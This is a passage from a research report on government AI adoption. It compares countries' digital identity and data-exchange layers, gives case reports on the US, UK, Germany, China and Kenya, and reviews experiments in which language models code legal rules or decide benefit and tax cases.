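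Saudi Arabia almost certainly progressed more slowly than its rise in the ranks would suggest. It started Yesser, its e-government programme, in 2005, and agencies could exchange data through a shared government platform well before 2020. The World Bank also changed how it collected data. Its staff compiled the first edition from public sources, but for 2022 they began to ask officials directly, which would have greatly helped a government with good systems and poor publicity. Part of the rise therefore reflects better reporting of infrastructure that already existed, though nobody can tell how much from the ranks alone.

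Ukraine's dates are a better guide to how long building such a system takes. After four years of research, Ukraine took three years to develop and test Trembita, and another five to go from 30 connected registers to 181. A state that started development in January 2027 and matched Ukraine's pace would open its exchange layer in 2030 and reach Ukraine's current coverage in about 2035. Richer states and states that use AI to write the connecting software might go faster, but persuading a reluctant tax authority to share its data would still take time.

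If METR's trend held, AI time horizons would double ten times in the three years before the new layer opened, a thousandfold increase. Countries that already have the layers therefore have an advantage in launching a service agent this year, but the advantage may not last.

### Comparing the lags

Estonia launched its first AI service that relied on its identity and data exchange layers more than 18 years after those layers came into use. India took 13 years and Ukraine under six. These gaps mostly reflect when AI became good enough, so the country that built its layers last looks fastest. It is fairer to count from 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT was released and every government gained access to models that could hold a useful conversation.

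| Country | Digital identity | Data exchange | First AI service to rely on them | Months after ChatGPT | What AI can complete for a citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2002 | 2001 | Scoring of jobseekers, 2020 | Earlier | No transactions through Bürokratt (June 2026) |
| India | 2010 | DigiLocker, 2015 | Kisan e-Mitra, September 2023 | 10 | A check on a payment (2025) |
| UAE (Abu Dhabi) | 2018 | Separate federal and emirate systems | Assistant in TAMM, October 2024 | 22 | Recurring renewals and bills, on the government's account |
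| Albania | 2009 | 2010s | Diella, January 2025 | 25 | Documents from e-Albania, with an unclear share of the work |
| Ukraine | 2020 | 2020 | Diia.AI, September 2025 | 33 | Four kinds of document (September 2026) |
| Singapore | 2003 | Myinfo, 2016 | Main tools do not rely on them | Not applicable | Staff assistants, not citizen services |

Among these countries, the age of a state's digital identity and data exchange systems does not predict how soon it adopts AI. Estonia has the oldest systems but does not yet offer a general agent that completes transactions. Albania, the UAE and Ukraine, whose portals became central to citizens' lives much later, have each launched one of some kind. The order also depends on the type of AI. Estonia was years ahead with a scoring system, and Singapore is far ahead with staff assistants.

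Digital identity and data exchange may work as a threshold instead. Diia.AI issues every document from a register it can query, to a person whose identity the state has already confirmed. A service agent can safely complete little without these layers, but once a state has them, ten more years of experience seem to add little speed. All the countries in this section already had both layers, so they cannot show how much the threshold matters. A working service agent in a state without them would be evidence against the threshold.

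### Layers, political direction or money

Among states past the infrastructure threshold, political direction best explains who launched first. Ukraine has had a ministry for digital transformation since 2019, and its minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, was also a deputy prime minister. He could connect Trembita to popular services, commission an agent and announce it himself. Albania's prime minister and the rulers of Abu Dhabi have similar control over their portals. Estonia let agencies join Bürokratt one by one and developed the software in public. That approach has advantages, but under it nobody can order 3,000 services to be added to a chat window by a certain date.

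The war gave Ukraine another reason to move quickly. Kyslyi told Euronews that pressure to maintain public services was speeding up adoption, EconoTimes reports. Displaced people who have lost their papers need to get documents wherever they are, and an app can provide them. Estonia had no comparable emergency and could spend more time on rules for agents.

Political direction only partly explains how quickly states adopt AI. Its role is easiest to see in hindsight, because countries credit their leaders for early launches but seldom blame them for late ones. It also affects the launch date more than later progress. Ukraine's leaders were able to put an agent on the portal in September 2025, but a year later it completed only four kinds of document. Albania's prime minister announced an AI minister in a single speech, and Estonia's early promises about Bürokratt also came from its leaders.

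Money poorly explains the order in which these states launched AI agents for citizens. Ukraine and Albania are the poorest of the European cases, yet both launched before Estonia, whose income per head is about five times Ukraine's. Abu Dhabi, with billions in funding, launched at roughly the same time as Ukraine. The models are cheap to rent, and Ukraine uses a commercial one from Google.

Money mattered for the identity and data exchange layers, and in Ukraine much of it came from abroad. The European Union funded Trembita's new version and better links between more than ten registries, according to *European Union Supports Ukraine's Digital Path to the EU*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service. Swiss and British aid supported Diia.AI. By 2025 Trembita was in heavy use, which is some evidence against the common-cause theory's prediction about donated infrastructure. But Ukraine's administration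 also had the will and the engineers to use it, which are harder for donors to supply than money.

Differences in caution may also explain part of the order. Ukraine released an agent in open beta and is adding services to it, while Estonia is working out how an agent proves its authority before letting one act, and will still be testing that in 2028. Ukraine is clearly ahead by launch date. Estonia's slower start will look like good judgement if a Ukrainian agent gives a certificate to the wrong person, or if Estonia's tests uncover a flaw that the Ukrainian public has already run into. Without published error rates, nobody outside the two governments can tell which approach is better.

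## Case reports: countries that adopted AI without those systems in place

Unlike the early builders, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, China and Kenya each lack a digital identity that most people use, a data exchange that most agencies have joined, or both. If these systems matter only to service agents, the five countries should still be able to quickly adopt staff assistants and scoring systems that run on one agency's own records. If these systems speed up every kind of AI, the five countries should lag in all of them.

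### The United States

The United States has no national digital identity system and no general data exchange layer. Most adults have a Social Security number, which agencies use to match records, and many federal websites accept a shared account called Login.gov. An agency that wants another's records normally signs a written agreement for each match, although since 2025 the administration has also begun merging some databases.

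Every year, agencies outside the Pentagon and the intelligence services must list their uses of AI for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 for 2025, up 105% from 1,757 the year before. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69%, because it starts from a larger 2024 total of about 2,130. Some of that growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to new reporting rules, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the 69% rise falls to about 51%.

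Most of the entries are not in full operation. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 that agencies have deployed or piloted. Brookings found that nearly 60% of entries were at the pilot stage or earlier, and FedScoop found that about 9% had been retired. Together, these figures imply roughly 1,100 systems in full operation, 700 pilots, and 1,500 still being developed or bought.

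Use is also concentrated, with the health department, NASA, Veterans Affairs, Energy and Justice accounting for 52% of the entries. Large agencies reported an average of 211 uses each, midsize ones 48 and small ones five. All of them work without a national identity or exchange layer, so that can't explain the gap. Part of the gap is due to large agencies doing more things. Brookings also points to money and staff, much as in Brazil, where municipalities trail federal bodies.

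#### How many of the uses are staff assistants?

The inventory cannot give a clear answer because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report 20 common kinds of use collectively, including drafting documents, summarising long reports, writing code and searching agency information. An agency whose 50,000 employees all use a chatbot can therefore list it once or leave it out of the individual entries.

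Three partial figures give a rough idea of the share of entries that are staff assistants. In 2025, 102 entries, about 3%, ran on some version of Microsoft's Copilot. The CIO Council's *AI in Action* classed roughly 46% of uses in the 2024 inventory as "mission-enabling", but that category includes finance, cybersecurity and buildings as well as office assistants. The closest proxy comes from *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office. It covers 11 agencies, whose reported uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Generative AI accounted for 282 of the 1,110, about a quarter, up from 32 a year earlier. Some of those will be public chatbots or medical tools, so the share of staff assistants was probably somewhat below a quarter in 2024.

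Staff assistants are far ahead of everything else when counted by people instead of entries. According to FedScoop, an OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. There are about two dozen such agencies, so that is at least 180,000 people. The true number is much higher, partly because a purchasing scheme made the tools almost free.

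The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, launched OneGov in April 2025 to negotiate with software companies as if the whole government were one customer. Agencies then got chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for between $0.47 and $1 per agency, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). By May 2026 they had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people. GSA's chief AI officer said the deals suited agencies that wanted to experiment on low-risk uses, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026). Access is closer to readiness than to adoption, since an employee may never open the tool.

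The best evidence of actual use comes from the Pentagon, which the inventory leaves out. Its chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, launched in December 2025 with 80,000 users. Six months later it had 1.5 million daily users, nearly half of the department's workforce, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026). The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, blamed the slow start on staff not knowing where to find the tool, what they could use it for or what the rules were. This matches the surveys, in which permission and guidance seemed to affect staff use more than digital infrastructure did.

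Governments can lose access to AI tools they get by contract. The administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Agencies had named Anthropic's Claude 25 times in the inventory. The cheap OneGov deals for the three chatbots were due to end on 30 September 2026. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, argues that by then staff habits make it hard to switch, which weakens the government's bargaining position. OpenAI's new agreement runs for 27 months from October 2026 and charges by use, at half the list price and with no minimum.

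#### What moved slowly

Scoring and analysis systems seem to have worked without the missing layers. Law enforcement accounts for 54% of the Justice Department's AI uses, and health and medical services account for 45% of uses at Veterans Affairs, which holds its own patients' records. Half of the Social Security Administration's 33 or so entries support benefits and other services. These agencies have large archives and a common personal number, which are most of what such systems need.

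Little in the inventory looks like a service agent that acts for a citizen across several agencies. That fits the threshold idea, but Brookings' interviews with federal technologists don't show that anyone tried to build one and failed because identity systems or records were missing. The technologists mostly described a shortage of skilled staff, fear of risk, and slow procurement and budgeting, and mentioned old systems and poor data as one obstacle among several. Agencies plan their budgets a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, so a pilot may be obsolete by the time that year begins.

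The United States has clearly been fast to adopt AI in government, but it is less clear that it has done so safely. Its agencies labelled 445 uses "high-impact", meaning that AI is the principal basis for a consequential decision or action. According to Brookings, more than 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency limits the risks.

### The United Kingdom

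Britain is an awkward case because it ranks among the top eight governments in the OECD's digital index and the top ten in the UN's, yet its own government describes its digital foundations as weak. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology surveyed more than 500 leaders in 120 public organisations for its *State of digital government review* (2025). Only 27% said their data infrastructure gave them a comprehensive view of their operations, and 70% said their data were not well coordinated or interoperable. An estimated 28% of systems in central government departments were legacy systems, up from 26% a year earlier. In 2021 there were 44 different accounts and ways for people to prove their identity to the state.

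The review's example of a "digital veneer" is Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners. People can apply online, but case workers then retype the information into several legacy systems. Computer Weekly reports that old systems at the tax authority, written in Cobol, a programming language from 1959, need additional software before they can share data. City AM's *Taxpayers on the hook over ‘dangerously outdated’ government IT systems* cites a think-tank finding that nearly a quarter of 319 legacy systems were in the highest risk category. A data centre company that would gain if the systems were replaced supported that work, but the figure is consistent with DSIT's own.

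None of this stopped departments from starting to use AI. DSIT's reviewers found more than 140 uses in central government, according to GovInsider's *Fragmentation as a major feature of the system*. The best known are a set of staff tools that DSIT named Humphrey, after the scheming civil servant in the television comedy *Yes Minister*. Civil Service World's *DSIT previews 'Humphrey' AI package for civil servants in £45bn productivity drive* describes what they do:

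- Consult sorts the responses to public consultations, work for which departments have paid consultants around £100,000 a time.
- Parlex searches parliamentary debates.
- Minute transcribes meetings.
- Redbox summarises policy and prepares briefings.
- Lex analyses legislation.

Each tool works on public documents or ones that a single team already has, so none needs an exchange layer. They have still spread at different speeds. The government's incubator tested Minute with 400 users in 22 councils, and Parlex was one of the tools in five departmental pilots in late 2025, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*. In May 2026 the incubator opened another tool, Extract, to all English councils. Extract turns old planning documents and maps into digital records, so AI is helping to build the missing infrastructure, as the substitutes theory suggests it could.

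Civil servants' survey answers suggest moderate use of AI overall. Dunton (2026) reports in *People Survey 2025* that 27% of respondents to the 2025 Civil Service People Survey said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The share who use it at all must be higher, since some users will save less time than that.

#### GOV.UK Chat

The government's public chatbot shows more precisely where missing records start to matter. GOV.UK Chat answers questions from about 80,000 pages of official guidance on GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service (GDS) ran two public pilots, one with 10,136 people on the web and one with 641 in an app. GDS reports in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, and that the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% refers only to questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions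 got an accurate answer. GDS counts incomplete answers as inaccurate, so many of the inaccurate answers will have been incomplete rather than wrong.

GDS also reports that 73% of app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. The app study lists only 45 survey responses. If the percentages come from those, the margin of error is about 13 points either way.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) released the chatbot in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 and officially launched it on 14 May. By the launch, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). That is about 300 questions a day, from 1.4% of the app's 563,000 registered users. GDS had not advertised the chatbot, so the gap with India's far busier chatbot for farmers is weak evidence about demand.

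Trendall (2026) notes in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the chatbot needed no records or data exchange but still took two and a half years to develop and test. GDS chose to raise its accuracy and have security experts attack it before opening it to everyone, so caution explains the delay better than infrastructure does.

Missing connections are a likelier reason the chatbot can't do more. Some pilot users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, which GDS cannot yet offer. Users sign in with GOV.UK One Login, the government's new shared account, so the state could know who is asking. But the chatbot asks people not to share personal information and filters out what they do share. A digital identity is of little use to an AI agent without records the agent is allowed to consult. GDS is experimenting with agents that complete tasks, and hopes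 eventually to pass users to the right department within the same conversation.

Dacombe describes tools like those from the incubator as "Phase 2 work", premature until the government has joined up its data. That seems right for Pension Credit, where a model that drafts a letter to a claimant won't spare the case worker from retyping figures into several systems. It seems wrong for Consult and Minute, which would gain little from a data exchange layer.

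### Germany

Germany's identity card has had an online function since 2010, but few people use it. Thousands of municipal offices hold the population records, and a 2021 law made the tax number the common key for matching people's records across registries. In 2025 the federal government and the states were still building the exchange system meant to connect the registries.

German agencies use AI, in some cases because records are not connected. The Federal Employment Agency, which also pays child benefit, uses AI to read the enrolment certificates families submit to show that an adult child is still studying. If the agency were connected to universities' records, it could look up the enrolment instead. Since 2017, the migration office has used software to estimate which Arabic dialect an asylum seeker speaks, as a clue to their origin when papers are missing. Both agencies use a model in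 place of a record. Mistakes are harder to catch because they have no record to check the output against.

Germany has adopted AI assistants for government staff more slowly than the United States, although these tools need digital infrastructure least among government uses of AI. Baden-Württemberg had its own text assistant, F13, built with the German company Aleph Alpha, and Hamburg has a similar tool. But more than a third of German officials in Public First's survey had never used AI at work.

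One reason may be control over data. Project Liberty Institute and Global Solutions Initiative's *Building Digital Infrastructure Ready for the AI Era* (2026), based on interviews with officials from 13 governments, lists Germany among the countries that insist on keeping sensitive data on domestic infrastructure. A ministry with that rule cannot simply accept a foreign company's offer of a chatbot for a dollar. Officials from Germany and other countries also described a lack of digital skills within their administrations as a binding constraint.

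Germany may be better prepared for later uses. Of the 13 countries, only Germany and Greece proposed a modular design in which AI services would share national building blocks such as identity. The others were in effect writing AI strategies for infrastructure not designed for AI. This evidence is about plans, though, and is not very firm. The interviewers spoke to one ministry in most countries, and their report gives the number of governments that answered a follow-up survey as seven in one place and ten in another.

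### China

China's data exchange is much more uneven than its identity system. Everyone has a resident identity number, and provincial apps such as Guangdong's let people log in and apply for services. But provinces, cities and districts built their own data platforms, so a district may not be able to see records that a national ministry holds.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and run. Within weeks, local governments including Guangzhou and the Shenzhen districts of Longgang and Futian announced that they had installed it. That February, Futian presented 70 "AI employees" for 240 kinds of task. It reported that the software corrected the format of official documents with more than 95% accuracy and cut the time spent checking them by 90%.

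Much of the speed came from the kind of tasks involved. Formatting a document, drafting a notice and sorting a resident's complaint need text that the district already has. Because the model was free to download, officials could also run it on government servers without sending data to a company or waiting for a large contract. This removed an obstacle that Germany still faces. Political fashion probably helped too, since a district that announced nothing would have looked slow next to its neighbours.

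The announcements are weak evidence of how much officials use the tools. The 70 "employees" are software roles, and any one of them might handle thousands of documents or none. China is also an imperfect test of the claim, because the best-known early adopters include some of its richest cities, such as Shenzhen, which have better data platforms than most. If poor inland counties adopted DeepSeek just as quickly and used it just as much, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

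### Kenya

Kenya has a busy national portal, eCitizen, which offers more than 22,000 government services, from tax filing to passports, but it lacks the connections behind it. Project Liberty Institute and Global Solutions Initiative describe the country as building connectivity, identity and services at the same time. Kenya is the only one of the five countries where the best evidence is about what AI could add rather than what agencies already run.

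Amol and Wanzare (2026), in *AI for eGovernance*, interviewed six users and held a roundtable with 11 other people, including two government service centre workers. The portal is almost entirely in English, with Swahili often limited to the headings, and it has no audio. A tax support officer said more than half of the tax site's traffic still came from cyber cafés, where attendants fill in forms for customers. Some taxpayers file a return declaring no income when they should have claimed an exemption. Students applying for loans lose money when a hurried attendant makes a mistake, and they must hand over personal data to get help.

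Language models could help with some of this without any of the three layers. Amol and Wanzare propose four tools, which would translate text, simplify its wording, read it aloud, and transcribe speech. A student could hear the loan form's questions in Swahili and answer them on a phone without paying an attendant, and the government would not need to connect any registries. The tax authority's existing WhatsApp chatbot could be a starting point.

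Kenya lacks the language data these tools need, and language data is not one of the three layers. Researchers have published collections of text and speech for Swahili, Dholuo and Luhya, but Kenya has more than sixty languages and nothing on the scale of India's Bhashini. A model that mistranslated a tax exemption would repeat the cyber café's errors and sound more authoritative, so Amol and Wanzare want people to review its output.

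The researchers' most ambitious proposal, an agent that completes whole transactions by voice in a person's own language, would depend on connected databases, so the missing layers would hold Kenya back. The evidence for all of this is thin. The researchers chose their 17 participants because they were easy to reach, so the sample can't represent the portal's users, and nobody has yet built or tested the tools in eCitizen.

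### Where each country falls

In the table, "strong" means a country has both a widely used digital identity and a data exchange between agencies. "Fast" means a type of AI is already widely used or completing transactions, and "slow" means it is still a pilot, a plan or little used. A country appears twice if its record differs by type of AI.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Layers strong** | Ukraine, Albania, United Arab Emirates (service agents); Singapore, Saudi Arabia (staff assistants); India (public chatbot); Estonia (scoring system) | Estonia (service agent) |
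| **Layers weak** | United States, China, United Kingdom (staff assistants) | United States, United Kingdom (service agents); Germany (staff assistants); Kenya (language tools and service agents) |

All three countries with service agents are in the top row, as the threshold idea predicts. But three countries picked at random from these twelve would all come from the top row's seven about 16% of the time. Countries in both rows have adopted staff assistants quickly, though Germany has been slow, probably more because of rules and skills than registries.

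Several placements are debatable. The United Kingdom would be in the top row on most international rankings, and its use of staff assistants is only moderately wide. Saudi Arabia's placement is based on an online survey of about 300 officials. India's data exchange is partial, and Albania's agent may do less of the work than its government implies. If Albania were moved to "slow", two service agents would remain, and both would fall in the top row by chance about a third of the time.

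### How far case reports can be trusted

Researchers and journalists write about governments that have done something notable. Suppose that 100 states have weak digital infrastructure and 10 of them adopt AI quickly, while 100 have strong infrastructure and 30 adopt it quickly. If observers write about 80% of the fast adopters but only 10% of the slow ones, the published cases will include 8 fast and 9 slow states with weak infrastructure, and 24 fast and 7 slow states with strong infrastructure. Quick adoption would then appear to happen in 47% of states with weak infrastructure and 77% of those with strong infrastructure, when the real rates are 10% and 30%. A threefold difference would look less than twofold, so well-known fast adopters with weak infrastructure may make infrastructure seem less important than it is.

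Governments also choose which numbers to publish. GSA said that AI was saving it 900,000 working hours, but according to FEDmanager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use*, automation with AI accounted for only about 400,000 of them. The other 500,000 came from employees pointing out processes the agency could improve. GSA also credits its AI agreements with $1.4 billion in savings. That figure depends on what agencies would have paid without the deals, and many might not have bought the tools at all.

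Disclosure can make a government's adoption of AI look worse, just as audits can make its errors look more common. American agencies must list pilots, abandoned systems and projects that have not started, so anyone can work out that only about a third of the entries are in operation. A Chinese district that stopped using one of its 70 "AI employees" would have no reason to announce it.

In June 2026, Estonia still only planned for its Bürokratt assistant to connect government databases so that people could renew identity documents in one place, but Amol and Wanzare present it as already doing this. A Kenyan official who thought the service already worked might expect too much of an AI agent and underestimate the importance of the years of work that Estonia had put into the registries behind it.

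## Experiments on turning law into code

The country comparisons did not test machine-readable law, so most of the evidence on it comes from experiments. Researchers ask language models to write rules as code, or to decide cases with and without rules that people have already coded. The experiments measure accuracy but not how quickly a government could start using AI, so they mainly test whether coded law makes AI safer.

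### How a rule becomes code

Suppose an invented state passes this rule:

> From 1 October 2026, a household with a monthly income below 1,500 receives a heating allowance of 80 a month. The income limit does not apply to a household with a child under three, unless the household owns a second home. The office may also pay the allowance in cases of particular hardship.

A programmer has to turn the definitions, conditions, exceptions and dates into exact instructions, and decide what to do about hardship, which the rule leaves to an official. One version looks like this:

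```
household = everyone registered at the claimant's address      # choice A
income    = average monthly earnings over the last 3 months    # choice B
infant    = any child in household under 3 on the claim date   # choice C

if claim_date < 2026-10-01:
    result = "refuse"
elif income < 1500:
    result = "pay 80"
elif infant and not household.owns_second_home:
    result = "pay 80"
else:
    result = "send to an official"                             # hardship
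```

The rule's wording doesn't settle any of the three marked choices. Under choice A, a woman who earns 1,400 and lets a room to her brother, who earns 600, has a household income of 2,000 and is over the limit. If "household" meant people who share their living costs, she would probably qualify. Choice B affects people with irregular pay. Someone who earned 900, 1,200 and 2,700 in the last three months was under the limit in two of them, but their average of 1,600 is over it. Choice C affects a family whose child turns three the day before they apply. Such choices can be serious. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the coded rule itself was unlawful.

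Clerks face the same questions, but two clerks may answer them differently, while code gives every claimant the same answer. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) describes a trade-off in which the programmer has to commit to one reading of the text, but spelling out that reading completely in code exposes gaps and contradictions.

The hardship clause can't be turned into code in the same way. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code and that provisions requiring judgement still need a person. The code above therefore never refuses a household because of its income, and instead passes the claim to a person who can.

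Real statutes are harder to code because one article often overrides another. In France, only families with incomes below a cap receive the full family benefits, but a separate article of the Social Security Code lifts the cap for families with one child in overseas territories. A programmer who coded the first article without finding the second would underpay those families whose incomes are above the cap.

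### National programmes

France has the longest record of running a major tax on coded rules. Its tax authority calculates income tax with rules written in its own programming language, which dates from 1990. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2021), in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, report that the system has become increasingly hard to maintain, partly because the authority has lost people who understood it. Programmers use workarounds when tax law changes. Early coding created lock-in, much as Estonia's early chatbot did.

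Catala, a newer French programming language, lets a programmer write a general rule and its exceptions separately, beside the text of the law. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents code for all of France's family benefits, which takes about 1,500 lines including the legal text. It also presents an online simulator that runs on this code. The public collection of Catala code now also covers housing benefits, inheritance and income tax. Catala's documented uses are still mostly simulation and research.

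OpenFisca, open-source software for modelling taxes and benefits, started in a French government research office in 2011. From 2014 it ran Mes Aides, an official website that estimated which benefits a household could claim. The estimates helped people decide whether to apply, while the benefit agencies calculated the actual payments in their own systems.

New Zealand's Better Rules began in 2018 as a three-week trial. Policy officials, legal drafters and programmers worked together on existing laws, including one that gives people on low incomes a rebate on local property taxes. They found that coding a rule while drafting it revealed problems early. The trial influenced similar projects abroad, but New Zealand still enacts its laws as prose.

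Denmark regulates how laws are drafted instead of publishing them as code. Since 1 July 2018, ministries have had to make new bills ready for digital administration, with simple rules, objective criteria and definitions that match existing government data. Danish drafters of the heating allowance would be expected to define "household" using a government register and to consider carefully whether they needed the hardship clause. That would make the rule easier to automate, but a family in unusual trouble might lose the chance to ask for an exception.

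Germany introduced a similar check for federal bills in January 2023, and its federal innovation agency, SPRIND, is working on ways to publish law as code. Both efforts are much newer than the French tax system, and German agencies don't yet depend on them for everyday decisions.

The Dutch government uses coded rules in the Omgevingsloket, the national planning portal, which citizens and businesses use daily. People who want to build or change something can use it to check whether they need a permit. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, studied 95 coded rule models behind the portal. Fifty determine whether an activity needs a permit or a notification, and 45 check whether an application is complete.

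Each model consists of tables that match answers to outcomes. In one model, the owner of a wind turbine must notify the authorities only if the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor wider than two metres, does not belong to a wind farm of three or more turbines, and does not stand in the North Sea. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, so an official can check them all by hand. Some of the other models have dozens of inputs.

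### Can language models write the code?

Coding law by hand is slow. Lorenzo and colleagues say each section of tax law takes hours, and the French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages that parliament keeps amending. If AI models could do this work, a state without coded law could catch up with less work.

Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute tested this between June 2024 and February 2025, using rules for SNAP (food aid) and Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes) in seven American states. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes four experiments:

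1. The researchers asked the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and the more capable GPT-4o, about eligibility. The models did worse when asked for all the criteria at once than when asked about each separately, and there was little difference among them.
2. They gave GPT-4o the official policy documents and asked for summaries. These were generally accurate but often incomplete or padded with irrelevant rules.
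3. They asked GPT-4o to fill in a template of rules for six states. Without the policy documents it got none of the income and asset limits right, although it got all the citizenship and work requirements right, which vary less between states. Access to the documents largely fixed this.
4. They asked GPT-4o to write working eligibility code. A simple prompt produced code that gave incorrect results, and detailed instructions produced partly correct code. A pipeline that went from summary to pseudocode to code produced a program that did not run.

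The third experiment needed the template to succeed, and people had to write it. Writing a template is much less work than coding seven states' rules, though, and several states could share it.

GPT-5.1, a newer model than GPT-4o, also had weak results on the Dutch rules. Graus gave it the legal text and each decision model's required inputs and possible outputs, and asked it to write the decision tables. On 58 decision models that could be run automatically, with 13,080 combinations of inputs, its code gave the same answer as the official code 51% to 53% of the time on average. For the decision models that check applications, which give yes-or-no answers, agreement was about 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

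The experiment probably understates what AI can do. Graus switched off the AI's extended reasoning, showed it only one example, and counted rare combinations as heavily as common ones. In 17 of the 24 tested models that choose between permits and notifications, a placeholder input was always false, which nothing in the law indicates. When Graus took the best of five attempts, the code matched the official version in every case for 19 of the 58 models, but an agency would still need someone who could tell which attempt was right.

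Small errors can also be hard to see. Lorenzo and colleagues collected 591 French legal provisions with their Catala translations and set aside 89 for testing models. For one provision, the correct code applied an amount of €8,181 from January 2023 until the end of September. A model wrote nearly identical code that applied the amount until the end of December, so it would use an outdated figure for three months. Most of their scores measured how closely the code resembled the correct version, so this code would have scored well on them.

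### Deciding cases with and without coded rules

The other experiments give AI models the facts of a case and compare two ways of deciding it. In the first way, the model reads the law and answers directly. In the second, the model only translates the facts into a form that a rules engine can use. The rules engine, which is ordinary software that always gives the same answer for the same facts, then applies rules that people have coded.

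In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested language models on 100 invented cases about nine lightly edited sections of American tax law. GPT-5 got 76 right and 24 wrong by itself. When given hand-coded law and five similar cases that people had already translated into code, it got 86 right and 9 wrong, and gave no usable answer in 5. The older GPT-4.1 gained much more, from 48 right to 87. Some of the gain came from the translated cases rather than the coded law.

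Jurayj and colleagues also estimated the cost to a company that paid for its mistakes, including American tax penalties. GPT-5 alone would cost about $299 a return, more than the $270 that filing costs an average American, and GPT-5 with coded rules would cost about $16. The $299 estimate is very uncertain because a few large errors account for much of it. That is a reason for an agency to worry, since average accuracy is a poor guide to the size of the worst mistakes.

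Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, ran a similar test on 12 models. Coded rules helped every model calculate tax, but all 12 did better by answering directly when asked whether a statement about a case was true. Many of those questions, such as whether someone counts as a dependant, need little arithmetic, and translating the facts for the engine adds a step that can go wrong.

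| Test | Cases | Model alone | Model with coded rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurayj and colleagues, GPT-5 | 100 tax amounts | 76% right | 86% right, 5% unanswered |
| Jurayj and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 100 tax amounts | 48% right | 87% right, 5% unanswered |
| Kordjamshidi and colleagues, 12 models | 96 tax amounts | 8% to 82% right | 72% to 88% right |
| Kordjamshidi and colleagues, 12 models | 272 yes-or-no questions | 83% to 95% right | 81% to 87% right |

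The test was probably in the models' training data, which made some direct answers more accurate than they should have been, so Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed the amounts in both the cases and the tax rules. GPT-5.1's accuracy on tax amounts fell from 82% to 66% when it answered directly, and from 83% to 77% with the engine. The change resembles a parliament changing a threshold, and the drop suggests that a model may partly rely on the old law in its training data. Even with the engine, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 85% to 70%.

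These comparisons favour the engine in one respect. The researchers calculated the correct answers by running the hand-coded law, so the engine's rules always counted as correct. The same problem is more obvious in *PolicyBench*, made by PolicyEngine, which publishes coded American and British tax and benefit rules and whose software descends from OpenFisca. In *PolicyBench v2* (MaxGhenis, 2026), models working alone came within 10% of the reference answer on 62% to 72% of questions about 14 programmes and 100 households. With PolicyEngine they scored 100%, but PolicyEngine also produced the reference answers. The result does show that the models could reliably send a household's details to the engine and report the result.

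Nested exceptions, like the second-home clause in the heating rule, can lead models to repeatedly reject eligible people. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, compared eight models with a rules engine on 225 scenarios covering British immigration, construction insurance and an invented law on spacecraft. Their company, Aethis, sells the engine, which matched the test's formal rules every time, as it was designed to. Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 spacecraft cases right in March 2026. When the researchers ran the seven failed cases ten times each, it rejected an eligible person all 70 times. A revised prompt cut the wrongful rejections from seven to four but led to 20 wrongful approvals.

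By April, most of those errors had disappeared, though the model's name had not changed. The improvement is good for applicants but a problem for an agency, because the supplier could also make the model worse without notice, and the accuracy test the agency ran before launch no longer applies to the system it is using.

None of these tests included an applicant who could leave out information. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* comes closer to real service, with 459 scenarios about SNAP and no rules engine. In June 2026 the models averaged 28% with no help, 33% with web search, 53% when they could ask follow-up questions, and 58% with both. By 12 October the best model scored 77%. Asking about the person's circumstances helped much more than looking up the law, so a data exchange that supplied earnings and household records might improve accuracy more than coded rules would. Models also struggled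 where the answer depended on how a local office works, which coding the statute would not capture.

### Is coding in advance still worth it?

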